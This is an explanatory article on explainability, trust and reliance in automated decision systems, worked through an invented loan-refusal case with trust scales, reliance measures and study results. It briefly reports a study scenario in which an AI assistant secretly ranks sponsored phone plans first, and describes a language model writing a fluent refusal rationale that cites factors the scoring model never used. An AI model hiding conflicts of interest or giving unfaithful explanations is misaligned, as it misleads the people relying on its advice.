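# Explainability and user trust in automated decision systems

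## What trust, reliance and explanation mean here

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case or recommends one to a person. Lenders use these systems to score loan applications, judges consult them before granting bail, and doctors use them to narrow down a diagnosis. Many run on machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past cases instead of using rules written by a programmer, and the derived rules are often too complicated for anyone to follow. Explainability is the extent to which people can get an understandable account of why a system produced a given output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) work on producing these accounts, and they commonly justify the work by arguing that people will trust a system more if they can see why it reached a result. Whether people do, and whether they should, depends on what "trust" and "explanation" mean,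 and researchers have used both words loosely.

Suppose a loan applicant earns £30,000 a year, has lived at the same address for three years and has missed two credit payments in the past twelve months. The bank's model estimates a 24% chance that she will default, which is above the bank's 15% cut-off, so it recommends refusal. A loan officer reads the recommendation alongside the applicant's file and agrees, and the applicant gets a rejection letter.

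### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The loan officer is the reviewer, the person who decides with the system's advice or checks its work. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking who is trying to interpret it, because people in different positions have different goals. In one of their examples, a loan application, the employee who faces the customer may simply be passing on a result whose logic senior staff settled long before. An officer who has no power to depart from the recommendation isn't really reviewing it, so no explanation will change what he does.

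A loan officer who can override a model's recommendation has to decide whether to follow it. The applicant's file may show that a bank's error caused the missed payments, while the model's input did not include that information. An explanation helps the officer decide if it shows that the missed payments drove the score.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, listed three things an explanation could do for a loan applicant: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. The lender may not want to provide all three. Tomsett and colleagues pointed out that it may fear that applicants who understand the scoring too well will game it.

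Someone who delegates the whole job is in a different position. Suppose the head of lending asks an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling outside tools, to fetch the credit report, check the payslips, run the scoring model and draft the letter. She watched none of these steps, so before she asks why the score was high, she needs to know which records the agent opened and whether the figures in the letter match them. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) drew a parallel between organisations and complex machines and wrote that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, which closely describes delegation to an agent.

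### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine acting on someone's behalf will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so the officer relies on the model when he acts on its output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and the officer's confidence in his own judgement can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

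In a well-known rival definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, treated trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a short paper that compares the two definitions, reconciles them by supposing that people form the intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive. An officer might think equally well of the model for a loan of £500 and a loan of £500,000, but be willing to follow it only for the smaller one.

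According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers take trust to be a kind of reliance with some extra factor, since a friend can betray us but a broken alarm clock can only disappoint us. On that view, much "trust in AI" would be confidence in a tool rather than trust. For the loan case, defining trust as an attitude is more useful because it separates trust from the behavior it is supposed to explain.

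Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that it is always relative to a "contract", a stated behaviour that people expect of the model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can do what the contract states. The bank's model might rank applicants well by risk overall and still score one ethnic group too harshly. An officer could then rightly trust it to rank applicants, but not to treat ethnic groups equally. They also hold that trust requires a perceived risk. The officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks being refused, or overcharged for, a loan she deserves.

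Each of the three can occur without the others:

- The officer thinks highly of the model, but bank policy says that staff must assess self-employed applicants by hand. He trusts the model and does not rely on it.
- He thinks the model is crude, but he has forty files to clear and must write a justification every time he departs from the recommendation. So he accepts it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, allow for this case, in which a person has little trust in a system and has to rely on it anyway. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about its source.
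- The model is excellent, but its predecessor was terrible and nobody at the branch opens it. It is trustworthy and has neither trust nor reliance.
- The model is poor, but it comes with a handsome dashboard, and the officer trusts it for that reason.

The dashboard case leads Jacovi and colleagues to distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. The officer's trust is unwarranted when it would not change if the model's predictions got worse and everything else stayed the same. This holds even if the model happens to be good, in which case he is lucky.

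The applicant doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. Jacovi and colleagues would speak of her trust only if she had a choice about whether the bank uses the model. She usually has no choice, so she bears the consequences of the officer's reliance without having trusted anything.

### Appropriate reliance

Even a trustworthy model gets some cases wrong, so for a given application it matters whether the advice the officer followed was correct. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names each of the four possible outcomes separately, and the table gives these names in brackets.

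| | The officer follows the advice | The officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right:** the applicant would have defaulted | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence): the bank avoids a bad loan | Under-reliance (detrimental override): the bank makes a bad loan |
| **The advice is wrong:** the applicant would have repaid | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence): the bank turns away a good borrower | Appropriate reliance (corrective override): a good borrower gets her loan |

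Older work on automation uses "misuse" to mean roughly over-reliance and "disuse" to mean roughly under-reliance. Lee and See link misuse to trust that exceeds what the system can do, and disuse to trust that falls short of it. They call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capability.

Calibrated trust alone will not put the officer's decisions in the right cells of the table. Suppose the model is right in 85% of cases and he trusts it to exactly that degree. He still does not know which cases it gets wrong. If he accepts every recommendation, he will be right 85% of the time, but Raees and Papangelis object to calling this appropriate reliance because he is merely complying. They favour a stricter definition from earlier work, which requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Quantifying that ability is a matter for the measures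 of reliance.

Explanations could plausibly help people anticipate a model's mistakes, even when the model's accuracy stays the same. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than chance. If its errors fall mostly on one group of applicants and an explanation reveals that pattern, an officer reviewing the applications can use the model for everyone else.

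The table also doesn't show that, in the loan case, nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank learns about the bad loans it makes but almost nothing about the good borrowers it turns away, so over-reliance on recommendations to refuse can continue for years without showing up in the accounts.

### Five explanations of one refusal

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, names feature attribution, counterfactuals and examples as the most common types of explanation in decision support. Two more types matter here: a description of the whole model and a rationale in ordinary prose. Here is what each might look like for the refused applicant, with invented figures.

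A feature attribution divides the result among the inputs. For example, it might break down an estimated risk of 24%, against an average of 10%, into +7 points for income, +9 for two missed payments and −2 for three years at the same address. In this additive form, the contributions sum to the gap between the applicant and the average. The officer can see that the missed payments matter most, but the figures are easy to misread as advice. Subtracting the 7 points for income gives 17%, which is still above the cut-off, but an above-average income could lower the estimate further than an average one would. An applicant would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 17% that no salary would have been enough.

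A counterfactual answers her question directly. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. In their definition, a counterfactual states that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v₁*, *v₂*, …, and that it would have returned *p′* if those values had been *v₁′*, *v₂′*, … and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* the model, one looks for the *x′* closest to *x* for which *f(x′)* falls below 15%.

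The choice of counterfactual depends on what "closest" means, which Wachter and colleagues do not settle. They suggest offering several counterfactuals, since the smallest change may be one the applicant cannot make. She cannot undo two missed payments, for example, but she may be able to raise her income. Because a new job could also alter other entries in her file, they allow counterfactuals that change several variables together. A counterfactual describes only the model, so it does not show that a higher salary would make her more likely to repay.

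American refusal letters fall well short of this. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator, states in its commentary on the federal credit rules that lenders must give a refused applicant the specific reasons or a notice of her right to them. America's Credit Unions, in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, quotes the same rules, under which failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the application. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Fannie Mae's *Adverse Action Form*, a sample letter from the US mortgage company, has a box to tick for income that is insufficient for the credit requested. The result resembles a feature attribution without the numbers. The applicant can dispute the reason if the bank has her income wrong, but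 she can't learn from the letter how much more she would need to earn.

An explanation by similar examples points to other cases: "Earlier applicants with comparable files received the same assessment. One earned £29,000 and had missed two payments; another earned £32,000 and had missed three." Loan officers may like this kind of explanation because they already think in cases, but they have to work out for themselves what the cases have in common. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) observes of a similar loan system that the model learned from earlier applicants and their repayment records. Those applicants might not want their details to appear in someone else's refusal letter.

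These are all local explanations, which cover one decision. A global description covers the whole model: "Missed payments carry the most weight, then income, then time at the same address. Estimated risk falls as income rises." An auditor or the head of lending could use that, but the applicant could not learn from it which factor decided her case.

Finally, a language model can write a rationale in free text: "Her modest income and recent payment difficulties suggest that repayments would strain the household budget, so refusal is the prudent course." This reads better than anything above, but it mentions a household budget, which was not among the scoring model's inputs. A language model could write the same sentence from the file and the decision alone, without access to the calculation that led to the 24%. Fluent prose is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning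 that it identifies what produced the output.

### Readable models and added explanations

It also matters where an explanation comes from. The bank could have used a model that people can read directly. Suppose its entire scoring rule was to give two points for an income below £35,000 and one point for each missed payment in the past year, and to refuse anyone with four points or more. The applicant scores four. The rule is both the model and the explanation, and she can work out her own counterfactuals by hand. The alternative is to train a model that nobody can read and add explanations afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc explanation.

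Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that the bank should use the readable model for decisions like this one. An added explanation, in her usage, is a second model that imitates the original. The imitation cannot be perfect, because the bank could then use it alone and would not need the opaque model. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a person looking at a single case cannot tell whether it is one of them. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong.

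An explanation can agree with a model's predictions and still misrepresent how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so an imitation of the model could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, which the original model never uses. A judge who read that rule would misunderstand how the model made its prediction.

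Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data is structured and has meaningful features, as it does in a loan file. She concedes that image recognition is harder, because deep learning has brought large gains there and it is less clear what a readable model would look like.

Her argument about imitation is weaker against some added explanations than others. The bank can check a counterfactual by running the model again with £45,000 in the income field. If the recommendation changes, the counterfactual is true without imitating the model, though it doesn't describe the rest of the model. Readability also has limits. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson may follow every branch of a small decision tree and still not know whether its reasoning is good, because they have no prior view of what good reasoning about the task would be.

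### Three separate questions

Suppose the bank adds one of these explanations to the officer's screen. To find out whether it worked, the bank might ask whether the officer now trusts the model more, whether he makes better decisions, or whether the explanation accurately describes the model. People who say that explanations build trust often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ. The paragraph about the household budget might be false and raise his trust without changing his decisions. An accurate attribution might show him that the model relies heavily on something irrelevant, in which case his trust should fall. Jacovi and colleagues count that as a success for explainability, since the officer should distrust an untrustworthy model, but a bank that measured only his trust would record a failure.

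## How studies measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, since nobody can observe an attitude directly. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Reliance is easier to observe. Researchers give people a set of cases, show them a system's advice and count how often they follow it. Many experiments measure both trust and reliance, and the results don't always agree.

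### Trust questionnaires

The most common questionnaire is the Trust in Automation scale. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, describes work on the scale, which a journal published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Researchers often reverse the ratings of these five, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then average all 12.

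Jian and colleagues developed their scale from an analysis of words that people connect with trust. Expert reviewers for *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, objected that Jian and colleagues tested words, but the scale consists of statements. They did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements.

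In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) had 270 people in the US read a short story about an AI application and then fill in the trust scale. In one story, a virtual assistant had helped the reader choose a phone plan. Half of these readers learned that the plan had suited them, and the other half that it had poor reception and too little data. The average trust score was 5.0 in the first half and 3.4 in the second. In another study of the same size, a dishonest assistant put plans from paying companies at the top of its list without telling the customer. It scored 2.8, against 5.1 for an honest assistant. Scores on the scale therefore fall when an AI is incompetent or dishonest, at least in stories. Ratings of one statement, "I am familiar with the system", were only weakly related to ratings of the others, which makes sense because people can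 be very familiar with a system that keeps failing.

Rating 12 statements interrupts a person's work, so researchers typically use the scale only at the end of a task. McGrath and colleagues therefore made a short form, S-TIAS, from three of the statements that performed best, which cover confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. In two more studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short form separated good assistants from bad ones at least as clearly as the full scale did. In the study on performance, the short form averaged 2.66 for the bad assistant and 5.22 for the good one, compared with 3.45 and 5.05 on the full scale. Scores also fell when the assistant hid its sponsorship, although none of the three statements mentions honesty.

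In 2002, McKnight and colleagues developed questionnaires for e-commerce that divided trust into separate beliefs about a website's competence, benevolence and integrity. They tested the questions on a fictional legal advice site, with statements such as "LegalAdvice.com is competent and effective", and concluded that trust has several dimensions. Their 2011 version for software instead covers functionality, reliability and helpfulness, which are easier to attribute to a program than benevolence is.

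Some questionnaires about AI still include benevolence. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* includes the statements that AI "has the functionality needed to fulfil critical tasks" and that it "cares about our well-being". A loan officer could rate the first from his experience with the bank's scoring model, but it is unclear what he would mean by agreeing with the second. Scharowski and colleagues add that questionnaires about capability and benevolence measure how trustworthy a system seems, which influences trust but is not the same thing.

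Two studies that both report a change in "trust" may have measured rather different things, because researchers use many questionnaires and often reword them. McGrath and colleagues cite a review that found 30 separate scales for aspects of trust in automation. The names of the scales can also mislead. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) describes a scale that Körber published in 2019, whose 19 statements include "The developers are trustworthy" and "I already know similar systems". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications reword established scales, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and they note that researchers rarely check whether the new version still works.

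### What a single score can hide

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, because people who rated one high rated the other low. If they were right, averaging the ratings for all 12 statements loses little. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the US, who each watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system work properly and the other fail. The failing car didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

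They then compared two statistical models of the ratings. The model with a single underlying quantity fitted badly on every index they used. The model with separate quantities for trust and distrust fitted better, although it still missed the usual standard on one index. The two scores were closely related, with a correlation of −0.70, but this was well short of the −1 expected if they were exact opposites.

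Suppose one loan officer gives the bank's model a 4 on every statement. A colleague finds the model dependable but is still wary of it, so he gives it a 5 on every trust statement and averages 5.4 on the distrust statements. Both get an overall score of 4, although the first has no strong opinion and the second may be the better reviewer, since he uses the model and watches it closely. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. The short form can't provide a separate distrust score because all three of its statements are positive.

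McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of statements in the full scale, but they are less sure what the split means. The wording could have caused it, since people may respond differently to negative statements whatever the subject. They consider one overall score acceptable because people's answers to the 12 statements are highly consistent with one another. The correlations with mood in Scharowski and colleagues' data are some evidence that trust and distrust really differ. Trust had a correlation of 0.41 with positive feelings such as enthusiasm, compared with only −0.17 for distrust. Distrust was more closely correlated with negative feelings, at 0.46. But the mood questionnaire also has positive and negative items, so wording could explain some of this pattern too.

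The same correlations show how liking a system can affect its trust score. A person who enjoys using a system may rate it as more dependable without learning anything about how often it is right. A correlation of 0.41 doesn't prove this happened, since a system that works well is also more pleasant to watch. But if a new explanation screen raises both enjoyment and trust, the bank can't tell from the trust score alone whether the officer has learned something about the model or just likes the screen.

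A score can also measure trust in the wrong target. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human advisor, who in some versions had an AI assistant. They measured trust in the advisor, in the AI and in the two as a team. Trust in the advisor fell when the advisor missed an invalid course choice, even though every final schedule was correct, but trust in the AI did not rise correspondingly when it visibly caught the mistake. A single question about trust in "the service" would have hidden this difference. Similarly, a loan applicant who says she trusts the bank's decision may be thinking of the officer she met rather than the model.

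### Asking for an answer before and after the advice

To measure reliance, most researchers borrow a procedure from studies of human advice, the judge-advisor system. The participant is the judge and the AI is the advisor. With a loan officer as the participant, each case would go like this:

1. He reads the applicant's file and records his own answer, say "approve".
2. He sees the model's advice, say "refuse", along with an explanation if the study is testing one.
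3. He gives a final answer, which may be the same as his first.

The researcher also has to know the right answer. For loans, this means using past applications that the bank accepted, since only those have a known outcome.

Alternatively, researchers can show the advice together with the file. This is closer to everyday work, where the recommendation is already on the screen when the officer opens a case. But if the officer then refuses the loan, the researcher cannot tell whether the advice changed the officer's mind or whether the answer would have been the same without it. A comparison group without advice would show how much advice changes answers on average, but not which answers it changed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected an answer before showing the advice and four showed the advice from the start; some did both.

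Asking people for their answer first may change what they do. An officer who has to commit to an answer may study the file more carefully than usual, or defend his first answer out of pride. In either case the study would measure a kind of reliance that doesn't occur at the bank.

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate how far a person moved towards the advice:

*weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)*

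If a loan officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 24%, and revises his own to 17%, the weight of advice is (17 − 10) / (24 − 10) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that he ignored the advice, and 1 means that he fully adopted it. The formula is undefined when his initial estimate matches the model's, because the denominator is zero. It also doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

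### One hundred loan cases

Two simple measures for yes-or-no decisions are agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice, and switching, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. Neither depends on whether the person or the model was right. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed two more measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of final answers that are right when the person started wrong and got right advice. Relative self-reliance is the same share when the person started right and got wrong advice.

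An invented example shows why it helps to have both measures. A loan officer decides 100 applications, and the model is right in 80 of them. On his own, he is right in 50 of those 80 and in 12 of the other 20, or 62 in total. The model can therefore correct him in 30 cases and mislead him in 12. In the other 58 they agree, and he keeps his answer. The bank tries two explanations. With explanation A, he adopts 15 of the 30 useful corrections and resists 9 of the 12 harmful ones. With explanation B, he adopts 27 of the useful corrections but resists only 2 of the harmful ones.

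| Measure | Formula | Explanation A | Explanation B | Always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final answers / all cases | 74% | 79% | 80% |
| Agreement | final answers that match the advice / all cases | 76% | 95% | 100% |
| Switching | changes to the model's answer / initial disagreements | 18/42 = 43% | 37/42 = 88% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | cases that end right / cases with a wrong start and right advice | 15/30 = 50% | 27/30 = 90% | 100% |
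| Relative self-reliance | cases that end right / cases with a right start and wrong advice | 9/12 = 75% | 2/12 = 17% | 0% |

Accuracy and agreement are higher with B, but the officer has almost stopped rejecting bad advice. He would have got 80 cases right by always following the model's advice, so with B the bank is paying for a review that makes the results slightly worse.

The two relative measures also show how well he tells good advice from bad. With A, he switches in 50% of disagreements when the advice is right and in 25% when it is wrong, a gap of 25 percentage points. With B, he switches in 90% and 83%, a gap of 7 points. Someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would be expected to score 50% on both measures and have no gap.

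A bank might still prefer B, depending on what mistakes cost. Compared with A, B leads the officer to adopt 12 more useful corrections and 7 more harmful ones. A becomes the better choice if adopting a harmful correction costs more than 12/7, or about 1.7, times as much as missing a useful one. The choice also depends on the model's accuracy. If a change in the economy made the model less accurate, while the officer's initial accuracy and switching rates stayed the same, A would produce more right answers than B once the model's accuracy fell below 70%.

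With either explanation, the officer's accuracy is well below what it could be. If he accepted all 30 useful corrections and rejected all 12 harmful ones, he would be right in 92 cases, more than either he or the model gets right alone. In the remaining eight, both he and the model are initially wrong.

Relative self-reliance is calculated from only 12 cases here, so a single decision changes it by about 8 percentage points. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, which gives researchers fewer chances to test whether people would resist them.

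### Competing definitions of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 results. They found three competing views of what should count as appropriate reliance. Ten studies take what they call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final answer and ignores the first answer. Ten take the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two take the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues (2023), which is about whether the technology's influence on a person does good or harm. The table shows how each view classifies the eight possible cases.

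| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
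| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The main dispute is about cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. On the traditional view, the eight loan cases that both got wrong count as over-reliance, although the officer would have made the same mistakes without the model. Schemmer and colleagues object that this confuses relying on advice with happening to share its errors. Their own measures leave such cases out. But an explanation might show the officer a flaw in the model's reasoning, and he might then notice the same flaw in his own and change his answer.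 On the appropriateness view, the explanation would get no credit for this.

The choice of measure also affects whether an intervention seems to work. Raees and Papangelis report mixed results for interventions such as explanations, second opinions and designs that make people think before they see the advice. They count seven studies with a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect. These numbers are hard to interpret because the studies didn't all measure the same thing. In the review, 13 studies reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. In the loan example, replacing A with B cuts under-reliance from 15 of the 80 cases with right advice to 3, but raises over-reliance, on the traditional view, from 11 of the 20 cases with wrong advice to 18. If a researcher measured only one of the two, the choice would decide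 whether B looked like a success or a failure.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

A trust score can be a convenient substitute for counting what people do only if it predicts their behavior. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues note in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that designers routinely treat trust as a goal, even though it may not perfectly predict whether people rely on technology or comply with alarms.

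The best evidence for the questionnaires is that trust scores predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendation in all four of McGrath and colleagues' studies. Together with background factors such as age and which story people had read, the scores accounted for at least 70% of the variation in these intentions. But people answered the questions about trust and intentions in one sitting, about a system they had only read about. The statements are also close in meaning, so someone who agrees with "I can trust the AI assistant" is likely to agree with "I would follow the system's recommendation". McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act as they intend, and they call for tests against actual behaviour.

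In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) examined two shortcuts that researchers use to evaluate explanations. One is the proxy task, in which people look at an explanation and predict the AI's answer instead of making a decision with the AI's help. The other is to ask people which system they trust and prefer. Neither shortcut predicted how well people did when they made real decisions with the AI's advice. A proxy task could mislead because a loan officer, for example, might learn to predict every refusal the model will recommend without knowing which ones are mistakes.

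Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which users preferred and trusted one interface even though they made worse decisions with it. In Schuff, Adel and Vu's own experiment, 200 people used a program that classifies the sentiment of a text. The researchers varied whether the program gave explanations and how randomly it behaved. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how well people predicted its output. Extra randomness made predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable. People who trusted the program more were also worse at predicting its output. This correlation doesn't show that trust made their predictions worse, but a bank, for example, could not use trust scores to find out which officers understand a model.

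Self-ratings of skill have a similar weakness. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies that compared how much people thought they knew about AI with their test scores. The correlation was 0.055, and its confidence interval included zero. All three studies came from one research programme and measured knowledge, not trust, so they are only indirect evidence about trust questionnaires. Verí says more directly that a trust score records a person's judgement about a system and is not evidence that they can do the task correctly. This matters more when someone has to supervise an AI agent. Verí reviewed 24 publications and found no validated test of all the skills that job requires, including limiting the agent's permissions, recovering from errors and checking evidence that the work is complete.

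### Who takes part, and what they stand to lose

Measures of behaviour have their own problems, because the participants usually have nothing to do with the decision in real life. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers paid to do small online jobs. Nearly half of the studies gave participants tasks that didn't match their expertise, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a working model. The studies averaged 309 participants, but even a sample that size can't show how loan officers behave if the people in it have never assessed a loan.

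Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people rely on wrong advice less when a correct answer is clearly worth the effort, as with an email to their boss, than when little depends on it, as with judging the mood of a tweet. This suggests that low-stakes experiments exaggerate over-reliance. Experiments could also understate it, because a participant with twenty short cases and nothing else to do may check the advice more thoroughly than an officer with forty files to clear by the end of the day.

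Most of these experiments also use classification tasks with fixed right answers. That format suits an officer's decision to accept or reject a recommendation, but not how he uses a refusal letter drafted by a language model, because he might keep one paragraph, correct a figure and delete the rest. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for this kind of reliance.

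### Tracking trust during use

Trust changes as people gain experience with a system. A user may follow a model closely for a month, see one embarrassing mistake, and then ignore the model for the next two months. Most reliance studies apply fixed measures to one-off interactions, so they can't show such a change.

Repeating a short questionnaire is the simplest remedy, and McGrath and colleagues designed S-TIAS partly for that purpose. They expect some studies to need something even less disruptive, and are working on a single-question measure. But repeatedly asking people whether they trust a system may also change how they think about it.

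Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to reduce the dependence on questions. They built a chatbot that updates an estimate of the user's trust during a conversation. The estimate combines the user's acceptance or rejection of each output with self-ratings, and acceptance carries about 85% of the weight. The chatbot also keeps an estimate of its own trustworthiness and calculates the gap:

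*gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness*

The program treats the user as trusting too much if the gap goes above a set threshold, and too little if it falls equally far below zero. Either way, it displays a warning and prompts the language model to respond, for example by explaining or correcting its answer. Ding and colleagues ran 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, with 144 recorded steps. Their design called for explanations when users trusted too much, but in all six cases where they observed a correction, it was the correction that narrowed the gap. Six cases are too few to show whether corrections work better than explanations.

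Both estimates in the calculation are open to question. The estimate of trustworthiness starts from a general benchmark, so it may be badly off for the task at hand. It then changes according to an observer's judgements about each event, rather than measurements of whether the answers are correct. The estimate of trust counts acceptance as a sign of trust, so an officer who thinks the model is crude but accepts its recommendations to save time would be logged as a trusting user. The program might then warn him about a system he already distrusts.

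## Whether explanations make people trust a system more

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI. The programme aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, as quoted in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025). That aim allows for trust to fall when a system is poor. Atf and Lewis tested a simpler assumption, which they call common, that making a system more explainable makes people trust it more.

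### A weak average correlation

Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. They selected the studies from 1,305 records, which they found by searching three databases for work from 2017 to 2024. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with explainability.

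An effect that explains 4% of the variation in trust might still be noticeable. Suppose a bank gave explanations to half of its loan officers and found a correlation of 0.196 between having explanations and trusting the model. If trust scores in each half followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen officer with explanations would trust the model more than a randomly chosen officer without them about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

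The confidence interval is narrow because it describes the average correlation, even though individual studies differed a lot. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation is close to zero in some settings and a little under 0.4 in others. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a particular bank.

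The estimate is also less reliable than its three decimal places suggest. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but 30 of their 90 studies measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, and they don't explain how they got correlations from these. Later in the paper, they give the correlation as 0.194. They describe the relationship as moderate in the abstract but usually as weak in the text. Weak is correct on the scale they use, which classes correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. They also excluded generative AI, so the estimate doesn't cover, for example, a language model that explains why it refused a loan.

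Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations cause trust. Atf and Lewis treat explainability as the cause, but an officer who already trusts the model may find its explanations clearer. To rule this out, researchers have to give explanations to some people, withhold them from others and compare the two groups.

### Losing in court

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin ran an experiment of this kind from the point of view of people subject to the decisions. They chose court rulings, where AI already has a role. Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems* mentions its use for sentencing in the US, Taiwan and Malaysia, and a German court that uses it to draft template text for judgments on air passengers' claims.

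UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation.

Cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Participants' intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it reached its recommendation.

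These are large changes for a few sentences of text. The press release doesn't include how much the answers varied, but with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would be unremarkable on a seven-point scale, the rise in cognitive trust would be more than twice what Atf and Lewis's average implies. The rise may be large partly because trust started low. People in the comparison group knew only that an AI had helped a court to rule against them, so almost any information could have reassured them. Even with an explanation, cognitive trust was barely above the midpoint of the scale, affective trust was below it, and the average participant still leaned towards appealing.

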